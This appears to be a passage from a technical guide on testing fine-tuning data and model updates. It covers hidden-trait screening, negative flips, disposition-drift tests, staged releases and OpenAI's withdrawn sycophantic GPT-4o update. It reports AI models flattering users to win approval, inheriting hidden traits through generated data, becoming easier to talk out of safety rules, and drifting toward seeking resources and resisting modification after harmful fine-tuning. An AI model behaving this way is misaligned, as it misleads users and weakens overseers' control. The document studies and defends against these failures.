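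Applying this method to Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, revealed signs that it rewarded some unwanted behaviour. A model trained on Dolci was easier to talk out of its safety rules than the same model before that training, even though nobody had planted anything in the data.

Once a reviewer has found an unwanted concept, deleting the examples is only one option. The team can instead subtract the concept's score, $s$, from the reward signal, $r$:

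$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. An answer then gains nothing just from expressing the concept. Bhalla and colleagues tried several remedies after adding traits such as formality and overconfidence to 5% of the training prompts. For broad, diffuse traits, deleting the words that expressed the trait was less reliable than the other remedies, including changing the reward.

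*From Data to Behavior* proposes a different internal measure. It averages the model's activations over the candidate data and adds that average to the base model's activations as it answers test questions. If the answers become biased or unsafe, training on the data may have the same effect. This takes much less compute than training. It also fits the finding by Blank and colleagues that subliminal learning often works like a single steering vector. All these methods need access to activations, so a company that fine-tunes a model through a provider's website can't apply them to that model.

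In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) instead look for a hidden trait in the weights, without knowing what the trait is. One teacher model writes datasets for several different tasks, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each. The copies learn different skills depending on the task, but a trait that the teacher passes on through everything it writes should change every copy in nearly the same way.

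The method therefore looks for a direction in which the weights change consistently. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average weight change and $S$ is a table of how much the changes vary between copies, the estimate is

$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

When the directions vary independently, this means dividing the average change in each direction by the variance of the changes. Suppose five copies move by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 in one direction, and by 2, 8, 5, 1 and 9 in another. The average change is five times as large in the second direction, but the variance is 10, compared with 0.004 in the first. Dividing gives 250 for the first direction and 0.5 for the second, so the small, steady change stands out.

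The researchers then exaggerate that change in a model and read what it writes. They tested this with a Qwen model, seven tasks and teacher models with a favourite animal. When the change was exaggerated, the model started mentioning the animal in answers about other things. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill.

Egan and colleagues describe the method as a screening procedure because it always returns a direction, even when no trait exists. It will also miss a trait that passes through some datasets and not others. They argue that such a trait is less dangerous because the student won't inherit it reliably. Their argument is reasonable for a general disposition but less convincing for a fault that causes harm in one setting, such as a bias that appears only in medical answers. Animal preferences are among the simplest traits, so the method still needs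 tests on more complicated ones.

### Forecasts and pilot runs

Because frontier models did poorly on their question, Chen and colleagues built a forecaster that learns from earlier training runs. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 faults became more common. They counted a fault only if it rose by more than harmless fine-tuning would explain. They trained the forecaster on results from the weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, with datasets it had not seen.

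A language model first reads the dataset and rates it. A simple formula then turns four numbers into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1\alpha+w_2\gamma+w_3B+w_4b)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is how often the fault emerged in earlier runs, $\gamma$ is how coherently the data pushes towards that fault, $B$ is the strongest push towards any fault, and $b$ is how often the model shows the fault before training. The earlier runs determine the values of $w_0$ to $w_4$. Of the two ratings of the data, $\gamma$ and $B$, the formula relies almost entirely on $B$. This suggests that the forecaster is better at recognising a generally bad dataset than at predicting which fault it will cause.

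Given one random case in which the fault emerged and one in which it didn't, the forecaster gives the first a higher probability 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the 17 frontier models that were simply asked for a forecast scored between 48% and 65%. Models asked to predict the effect on themselves did slightly worse than guessing.

Eighty percent is an improvement, but it isn't enough for automatic decisions. On the balanced test, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. If it is equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases, and faults emerge in about 22% of cases, as in the study, only about four in ten of its warnings would be correct. A warning is therefore a good reason to test a dataset more thoroughly, but not to discard it.

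Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a real fine-tuning dataset that OpenAI's content filter had passed. Removing the examples that the forecaster flagged generally reduced misbehaviour on multiple-choice questions, but did not consistently reduce it more than deleting the same number at random. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, filtering had no detectable benefit, perhaps partly because the forecaster had learned from multiple-choice results. The work was also limited to datasets of 1,000 examples and to training without reinforcement learning.

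A more direct check is a pilot fine-tune, which means training a small model on the data and seeing what it does. Ye and colleagues' collection of datasets is encouraging evidence that the results carry over to other models. They built all the datasets using a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, then trained five other Qwen and Llama models on each one. For 72% of the datasets, the behaviour became more common in all five. The largest model had 14 billion weights, and 82% of the datasets affected it.

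The rate varied with the behaviour, from 55% for bad answers about drunk driving to 85% for the nineteenth-century persona. It was also lower when the behaviour was hardest to identify from the data. Of the datasets where three language models had all identified the behaviour, 84% affected all five models, compared with 53% of those where none had. Pilots and readers are therefore likely to fail on some of the same datasets.

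These figures also don't show how often a dataset that leaves the small model unchanged will harm a larger one, because every dataset in the collection had already changed the small model. They only measure how often a warning from a pilot holds for another model. In a related test, Chen and colleagues gave language models a table of how weaker models had behaved after the same fine-tuning. Their forecasts were still worse than those of the trained forecaster, which had no such table, possibly in part because the language models used the table badly.

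A pilot should match the planned training as closely as the budget allows. Some of Ye and colleagues' datasets lost their effect on a second training run, so one clean pilot is weak evidence that a dataset is safe, and several are better. The choice of pilot model matters most when another model wrote the data, because a small model from a different family could easily miss a trait that passes mainly between models with the same base. No pilot will reveal a backdoor unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

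A company pre-training a large model may only be able to afford a trial run on a small one. The shop can skip the small model, because training on 12,400 conversations costs little. It can fine-tune several copies of the real model and test them before any customer uses them.

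## Comparing a new version with the old one

After fine-tuning several copies of its assistant, the shop has to decide whether one of them should replace the version customers use now. Teams usually give the old and new versions the same test and keep whichever scores higher. But the scores show only how many questions each version got right, so the shop has to compare the answers question by question to find out what the update broke.

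### What a better average can hide

Suppose both versions answer the same $N$ questions. Let $R$ be the number that both get right, $N_+$ the number that only the new version gets right, and $N_-$ the number that only the old version gets right. The old version then has $R+N_-$ correct answers and the new one has $R+N_+$, so

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{(R+N_+)-(R+N_-)}{N} = \frac{N_+-N_-}{N}$$

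The change in accuracy is therefore the positive flips minus the negative flips, as a share of all questions. The term "negative flip" comes from Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, who studied image classifiers at Amazon. Churn also includes the $N_d$ questions that both versions get wrong in different ways:

$$\text{negative flip rate} = \frac{N_-}{N}, \qquad \text{churn} = \frac{N_++N_-+N_d}{N}$$

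*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) treats a switch from one wrong answer to another as benign. That is reasonable when all mistakes are equally harmful, but a new mistake can be worse than the one it replaces. For example, an assistant that used to send a refund a week late might now send it to the wrong customer.

Suppose a new version raises accuracy on a 10,000-question test from 90% to 91%. It gets 400 questions right that the old version got wrong, and 300 wrong that the old version got right. The negative flip rate is 3% and churn is at least 7%. The new version makes 900 mistakes, and a third of them are new.

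McNemar's test checks whether the gain could be luck. If neither version were better, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test therefore ignores the questions on which both versions were right or both were wrong:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(N_+-N_-)^2}{N_++N_-}=\frac{(400-300)^2}{400+300}\approx 14.3$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 14.3 or more about once in 6,000 comparisons. The new version is almost certainly more accurate on questions like these.

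That result doesn't show where the 300 new mistakes are. If they were all among 500 questions about lost parcels, and the new version corrected no old mistakes there, accuracy on lost parcels would drop from 90% to 30% and the statistic would still be 14.3. The test also counts every mistake equally and covers only the behaviour that the questions measure. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew had also looked good in pre-release tests.

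### How many correct answers recent updates lost

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive open models, with seven to nine billion weights each, on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The table below shows five of their 30 results. Its last column gives negative flips as a share of the questions the old version got right, rather than of all questions.

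| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5 | Programming (HumanEval) | +6.1 points | 10.4% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Competition mathematics (MATH) | +23.6 points | 20.0% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Multiple choice in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | +14.2 points | 24.7% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Competition mathematics (MATH) | +1.8 points | 55.2% |

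A new version can score much higher overall and still fail many questions the old one got right. Gemma 2 scored 14 points higher than its predecessor on the multiple-choice test but missed about a quarter of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly.

The highest figures probably overstate the damage, because a weak model gets some answers right by luck. The older Mistral model solved only 449 of 5,000 problems. If two models guessed at random on questions with four options, the second would get 75% of the first one's correct answers wrong without being any worse. Losses are stronger evidence of damage when the old version was reliable. Qwen 3 failed 31 of the 1,196 school mathematics problems that Qwen 2.5 had solved.

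Updates can also disrupt models that grade other systems, such as the shop's model G. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared grades from successive models with human ones. The models graded how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. The grading instructions stayed the same, and only the model changed.

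With short, direct instructions, 2.3% of all grades went from right to wrong between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. The figure was 6.7% from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 22.6% from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, and 28.0% from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but it fits the accuracy figures only as a share of all grades. GPT-4o Mini graded roughly 58% of the passages correctly, and GPT-5 Mini got nearly half of those wrong.

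The Llama update was a clear improvement overall. About 21.8% of grades went from wrong to right and 6.7% went from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by about 15 points.

Whether an update helps can depend on the prompt. Yu and colleagues also tried instructions that break the grading into a list of smaller questions. With these, GPT-5 Mini was more accurate than GPT-4o Mini, although 11.5% of grades still went from right to wrong. For most smaller updates, however, more grades went from right to wrong with the longer instructions than with the short ones. Customers therefore can't rely on a provider's published scores to predict how an update will perform with their own prompts.

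If the shop replaces model G, the assistant's measured accuracy may change even though the assistant stays the same. The simplest precaution is to have the same grader score both versions of the assistant, and to update the grader separately.

Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini grading three times, and overall accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points. But individual grades can change in both directions while the average stays the same, so some of the 2.3% could be ordinary variation.

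### How much would have changed anyway

Two models can differ even if nobody changed the training data or method. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) uses the term "prediction churn" for the differences in predictions that appear when developers retrain a network after a minor change or none.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed why an ordinary test can miss these differences. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. The training data doesn't favor any of these models, so incidental choices such as the random seed determine which one the developers get.

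The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On average, two of these classifiers disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs, despite their nearly identical accuracy.

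D'Amour and colleagues also trained language models to judge how similar two sentences are. The models all scored about equally well, but some associated professions with men or women much more strongly than others did. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. An engineer who retrained such a model and checked only its score could make it considerably more stereotyped without knowing it.

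A fair comparison therefore needs a baseline. The shop can train a second model with the old recipe and a new seed, then count the negative flips between the two old-recipe models. If changing the seed alone breaks 2.8% of answers and the new version with the refund data breaks 3%, the data probably isn't responsible for most of the damage. The baseline helps the shop find the cause but doesn't make the new version safer, because customers would still get all the broken answers.

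Variation between training runs also limits what a gain in accuracy can show. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add it to the usual error from having a limited number of test cases:

$$SE^2 = SE_{\text{test}}^2+\delta_{\text{old}}^2+\delta_{\text{new}}^2$$

Here $SE$ is the standard error of the difference in accuracy, and each $\delta$ is the standard deviation in accuracy between runs of one recipe. Adding test cases shrinks only the first term. If both $\delta$ values are one point, the standard error never falls below $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4 points. If we compared one model from each recipe, a one-point lead would then favor the worse recipe about a quarter of the time, even with unlimited test cases.

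Sanchez and colleagues took their estimate of one point from medical imaging studies with small datasets, and they expect less variation with larger datasets. A one-point lead would be convincing if the variation were 0.1 points, as D'Amour and colleagues measured on ordinary photographs.

The McNemar statistic of 14.3 is therefore good evidence about the two models tested, and the shop can use it to choose between them. It is much weaker evidence that the new training data will help the next time the shop retrains.

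Language models add another kind of variation because they can answer the same question differently each time. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to four small models, ten times each. It counted a question as changed if the number of correct answers out of ten differed by at least two between versions.

Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, with performance improving on 11.0% of questions and worsening on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, it rose by 2.8 points, with performance improving on 15.3% and worsening on 12.7%. Among questions where the method could detect a change, Llama 3.1 did worse than its predecessor in physics and Qwen 3 did worse in law, but each did better in the other three subjects tested.

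The cut-off is too lenient for questions that a model gets right about half the time. Even if the two versions are equally good at such a question, their scores over ten attempts each will differ by two or more correct answers about half the time. Cacioli checked the totals by shuffling which answers belonged to which version. Llama got worse on more questions than chance would explain, but Qwen did not. However, 71% of the changed questions for Llama and 84% of those for Qwen moved by at least four answers out of ten, well above the cut-off.

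Asking each question only once is even less reliable. Of the 425 Llama questions that changed by the ten-attempt measure, 42% did not flip when each version answered once with the randomness turned off. Of the 329 questions that flipped in the single attempt, 25% had not changed by the ten-attempt measure. A team that finds a worrying negative flip should therefore ask both versions the question several more times before blaming the update.

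### Comparing a version with itself

The most direct way to measure this variation is to test one version twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a test that includes this check. The test looks for disposition drift, a change in a model's general tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests.

The test has 30 questions about whether the model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. Another 35 prompts are harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate language model classifies the answers.

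In the "null test", each model answered everything twice under the same settings, so any difference between the two sets of answers was noise. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the difference in scores for seeking resources averaged 0.6 points, with increases and decreases offsetting each other, but its typical size was about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which matches the expected error rate of 5%.

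Kaplan also calculated the test's resolution, the smallest drift it would detect 80% of the time. For seeking resources, this was about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the acceptable answer, and 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving the detectable drift takes four times as many questions. A result of "no change" is informative only if the resolution is also reported, because the test could easily miss a smaller drift.

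Kaplan then fine-tuned a Qwen model on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. The comparison model was trained on correct answers to the same questions. The table shows the change in how often the model declined extra resources, both when it wrote out its reasoning before answering and when it didn't.

| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
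|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

A team that tested only with reasoning on could have approved the model trained on 75% harmful answers. If an engineer later switched reasoning off to save money, the drift would appear without further training. Teams therefore need to test each version under every serving setting they might use.

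An overall score could also have hidden the drift. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, training on entirely harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but lowered the score for declining extra resources by about 18 points.

Training on correct advice also lowered a Llama model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points, and the Qwen model's by 31 points with reasoning off. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence, but they show why it helps to compare a new version with both the original model and a model fine-tuned on harmless data. The shop could train one copy on the 400 refund conversations and another on 400 ordinary ones to separate the effect of the refund policy from the effect of further training.

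The unmodified Qwen model's scores also differed by up to about 3 points between servers, as much as the smallest drift the test could detect. Kaplan studied only two small models, and most of the drift came from deliberately harmful data, so the drift figures are not estimates of the drift an ordinary update causes.

### How many tests rare harm needs

A resolution of 3 points is far too coarse for a harm that should almost never happen. For such harms, a team usually runs many tests and hopes for no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

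$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a new version passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the team can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ tests rises from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the team needs about 47,000 tests to rule out the same rate.

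Showing that a rare harm has become more common takes even more replies. Kaplan calculates that an 80% chance of telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% requires about 4,000 independent replies from each version. By the same method, detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 replies from each.

Rewording the same questions is a poor way to reach these numbers, because a model that handles one wording well will probably handle the others well too. In Kaplan's data, this similarity as much as tripled the variance of a comparison. Writing 5,000 questions in six wordings each would therefore give a weaker guarantee than 30,000 unrelated prompts.

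Targeted testing can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the shop worries about dangerous advice on recalled products, and 1% of its requests concern recalls. Three hundred tests on recalls without a failure would put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate for those requests, which is 1 in 10,000 of all requests. This takes a hundredth as many tests as sampling from all requests, but it gives no assurance about dangers that nobody thought to test.

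### Keeping what the old version got right

The simplest precaution is a regression set, a fixed collection of questions that the team runs on every new version. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building it from the system's main tasks and past failures. The team would run it after any change to the model, the prompt templates or the way the system ranks documents, and after major changes to the documents themselves. They would look for broken requirements, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, and ignore harmless differences in wording.

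A fixed test set becomes less useful over time. Developers repair the failures it contains, so the pass rate can rise while the system gets worse elsewhere. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) recommend also running a fresh set that reflects how requests have changed.

They also suggest measuring how often the type of response changes, for example from answering a request to passing it to a person. The measurement needs no answer key, so a team can run it on thousands of real requests, but it can't detect an answer that has gone from right to wrong. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

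Abbas and colleagues also argue that limits on failures should hold for each affected group as well as on average. This takes more questions. A group that makes up 1% of a 10,000-question test has only 100 questions, and even if the model passes all of them, its true failure rate for that group could still be 3%. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% false alarm rate for each, an average of one group will seem to have changed even if none has. The team can test that group again with new questions before holding back the release.

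Developers can also train the new version to agree with the old one. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, show that using the old model as a teacher is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on churn. But plain distillation also teaches the new model the old one's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore give more weight to the examples that the old model got right. In simplified form, the new model learns to lower

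$$\sum_i \Big[\ell_i + w_i\,D\big(f_{\text{new}}(x_i),f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $x_i$ and $D$ measures how far the two models' outputs differ. The weight $w_i$ is larger when the old model was right, so the new model has more freedom to depart from the old one's mistakes.

Some updates need this comparison more than others. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that, in classification, negative flips (inputs the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) are most likely when developers add new categories. Adding a category can shrink the margin between the old ones, so that a slight shift can overturn even a confident answer. If software sorts messages into ten topics, for example, adding an eleventh could cause mistakes among the original ten.

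For language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) trains an adapter, which is a small add-on to the new base model. The adapter keeps the fine-tuned model closer to its predecessor. Cacioli reports that this reduced negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, by up to 40%.

Another approach is to reduce the random differences between training runs. Several new models that vote produce fewer negative flips, but running them all takes more computation. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that averaging the models' weights into a single model reduced negative flips as much as combining their predictions, without the extra computation at run time, though developers still have to train all the models. In *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, training copies of a network to imitate each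 other cut churn between retrainings by 35%, also without adding computation at run time.

When an update is meant to remove a bad habit, training the new version to copy the old one may pass the habit on, even through answers that are otherwise correct, as in subliminal learning. A team should therefore test for the habit again after this kind of training.

The remaining option is to keep both versions running and send some requests to the old one, but predicting which answers the new version will get wrong is difficult. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs, including the new version's confidence and how much the two versions' probabilities differed. They scored each sign by how often it ranked a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen other case. Guessing would score 50%.

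On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, low confidence ranked new errors correctly 82–85% of the time among questions the old version had got right. In real use, nobody knows in advance which questions the old version got right, and across all questions the figure fell to 59–63%. Differences between the versions' probabilities helped more often in harder mathematics and programming, but no signal worked best for every task and update.

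Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases to the old version in three comparisons:

- For Gemma on a programming test, this repaired five of 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three problems.
- For Llama on another programming test, it repaired 31% of the negative flips but left accuracy unchanged, because the old version failed other problems that the new one would have solved.
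- For Qwen on school mathematics, accuracy fell by 0.3 points.

The researchers chose the warning signs after seeing the results, so the one clear success is weak evidence. Routing also requires access to the old version, which a customer may lose when a provider switches a model alias to the new version.

### When people have adapted to the old version

An update can make an AI system more accurate and still make the people who use it perform worse. Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), using an abstract game in which people worked with an AI system. Users learn where a system tends to be wrong and check it there. If an update moves the mistakes somewhere else, they may trust the system in cases where it now fails.

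Suppose the shop's assistant makes 100 refund mistakes a month, 90 of them on orders paid for with gift cards. Staff have learned to check those orders and catch all 90, so ten mistakes reach customers. A new version makes 60 mistakes a month, 20 of them on gift-card orders. If staff still check only gift-card orders, they catch those 20 and the other 40 reach customers, four times as many as before, even though the new version makes 40% fewer mistakes.

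The abstract game was a sensible way to isolate this effect because nobody had prior experience that could distort the results. For the same reason, it can't show how large the effect would be among doctors or refund staff, who may check more carefully or notice the change sooner.

Bansal and colleagues also proposed a retraining method that adds an extra penalty for mistakes the old version did not make. It produced more compatible updates on three datasets while keeping accuracy high. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) builds on that work and explains that a larger penalty makes the update more compatible but can reduce accuracy. It reports that adapting the update to each user improved this trade-off on average, though the benefit varied widely between users.

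If the shop can't retrain the model, it could sort the negative flips by type of order before the switch and show staff which orders they now need to check.

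## Releasing a change in stages and watching it in use

A staged release gives the new version real requests gradually, so that a fault the tests missed harms fewer people.

The first stage is often a silent run, also called shadow deployment. The new version receives the same live requests as the old one, but nobody sees or acts on its answers. A week of this would show the shop any crashes, slow replies and kinds of request that its tests left out. It wouldn't show how customers react to the new replies, and it would cover only one reply at a time, because the customer's next message responds to the old version.

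Next, the team gives the new version to a small share of users. This is an A/B test if the team picks those users at random and compares them with users of the old version. The team can now see how users react, but only in a few cases. Suppose the shop handles 2,000 conversations a day and sends 5% of them to the new assistant for a week. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has about a 50% chance of never appearing in those 700 conversations. After full release, it would appear about twice a day.

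Some harms take months to build up, so a team has to keep watching after full release. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, releases its own radiology software. The clinic's team first checks that the right images reach the program and that it runs fast enough. Volunteer radiologists then try it in their normal work. If it proves safe and useful, the team typically releases it at one site before any others.

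### A silent run in breast screening

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammogram-reading system silently at 12 NHS sites in London (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). The system gives each mammogram a score and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using historical data, aiming to keep the system's recall rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's. They also aimed to keep the number of cases needing a further review to settle disagreements below 2.5 times the usual number.

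After about two weeks, the recall rates were far too high, so the researchers raised the threshold.

| Period | Service 1: AI | Service 1: first reader | Service 2: AI | Service 2: first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Raised threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The change brought the first service to the two-point limit but left the second well above it. No woman's care depended on the system, so the error did no harm.

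The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, would not have revealed the problem. It is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen case with cancer higher than a randomly chosen case without it. For individual breasts, the AUC was 0.98, the same as in the historical data. The system still ranked cases well, but too many healthy women now scored above the threshold. Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes, including newer scanners. In the historical data, the recall rate was 10.9% on one newer scanner model and 6.3% on its predecessor.

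The researchers watched the recall rate because they didn't yet know which women had cancer. The rate was a sensible substitute, but a system could stay within a limit on recalls and still recall the wrong women.

### Setting the stopping rule first

A stopping rule states which measures the team will watch, what result will halt the release and who has the authority to halt it. Writing the rule beforehand makes a bad result harder to explain away and lets the team account for repeated checks. If a team checks an A/B test ten times at equal intervals and stops whenever the difference passes the usual 5% threshold, it has about a 19% chance of stopping even if the two versions are equally good.

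*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test that controls the chance of a false alarm across all the checks. It raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence that

$$\bar R_t > R_0+\epsilon$$

Here $R_0$ is the normal error rate, $\bar R_t$ is the average error rate since monitoring began, and $\epsilon$ is the increase the team has decided to tolerate. Changes that barely affect accuracy therefore shouldn't stop a release.

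An average over the whole period reacts slowly to a late change. If the error rate is 2% for 90 days and then jumps to 6%, the average takes another 30 days to reach 3%. A team could restart the average after each update. For severe harms, such as sending a refund to the wrong person, the rule could be to stop after the first confirmed case.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran offline tests, expert reviews and an A/B test on a GPT-4o update before releasing it, but withdrew it soon after release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the fullest account. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

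OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

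A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight $w$, the honest answer's lead is

$$(1-w)(0.8-0.6)+w(0.6-0.9)=0.2-0.5w$$

If two changes each raised $w$ from zero by 0.25, each would look safe on its own, because the honest answer would still lead by 0.075. Together they would raise $w$ to 0.5, and the flattering answer would lead by 0.05.

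The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process didn't test for it. The company decided to launch because users had responded well.

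The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

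The testers' unease could have stopped the release, but OpenAI overruled them because their unease was subjective and the measurements were positive. The A/B test could provide little independent reassurance, because training had rewarded answers that users approved of and the test also counted users' approval. A more flattering model could do well on both. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

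In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, software developer Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. That is a fair criticism of this release, but it is less certain as a general rule because OpenAI didn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. Instead of always deferring to testers, a company could delay a release until someone has turned a vague complaint into a specific test. For sycophancy, a tester could ask the same question while claiming opposite opinions and see whether the model agrees with both.

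OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. It later concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It called its explanation of the cause an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

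### Comparing new inputs with old ones

After a release, many teams monitor the inputs, because they can do so without knowing the correct answers. They compare recent inputs with a reference set, usually taken from the training data or from a period when the system worked well.

The population stability index sorts inputs into groups and compares each group's old share, $p_i$, with its new share, $q_i$:

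$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose the shop sorts its requests into three groups.

| Type of request | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Refunds | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Faulty products | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

Requests about faulty products have grown by half, but the index is about 0.063. That is below 0.1, the usual mark for a minor shift, and far below the standard alarm level of 0.2. If the assistant gets 10% of those requests wrong and 2% of the others, its overall error rate rises from 3.6% to 4.4%, so the same number of requests would produce 22% more mistakes without setting off the alarm.

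A fixed alarm level also doesn't adjust for the amount of data. With $k$ groups, $n$ new inputs and a large reference set, chance alone gives an average index of about $(k-1)/n$. For three groups and 2,000 requests, that is 0.001, so the shop's 0.063 is clearly a real change. For ten groups and 50 inputs, the average from chance alone is 0.18.

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) reports a simulation in which small samples caused false alarms. Each day's data came from the same dataset for 30 days, so there was no drift to find, and the alarm threshold was the standard 0.2. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on an average of only 1.6 days with 200.

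The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits a single number, such as the value of an order. For every possible value $x$, it finds the share of old orders at or below $x$ and the share of new ones, then takes the largest gap:

$$D=\max_x |F_{\text{new}}(x)-F_{\text{old}}(x)|$$

If 40% of old orders cost £20 or less and 55% of new ones do, $D$ is at least 0.15. With 200 orders in each set, a gap above about 0.136 would arise by chance about 5% of the time, so a gap of 0.15 would raise an alarm. With 20,000 in each, the threshold falls to 0.0136, and the test will flag changes too small to matter. Testing each number separately can also miss a change in how they combine. For example, expensive orders and new customers may each be as common as before, even though most expensive orders now come from new customers.

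Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole records. It uses a similarity score, $k$, which is near one for two very similar records and near zero for very different ones:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

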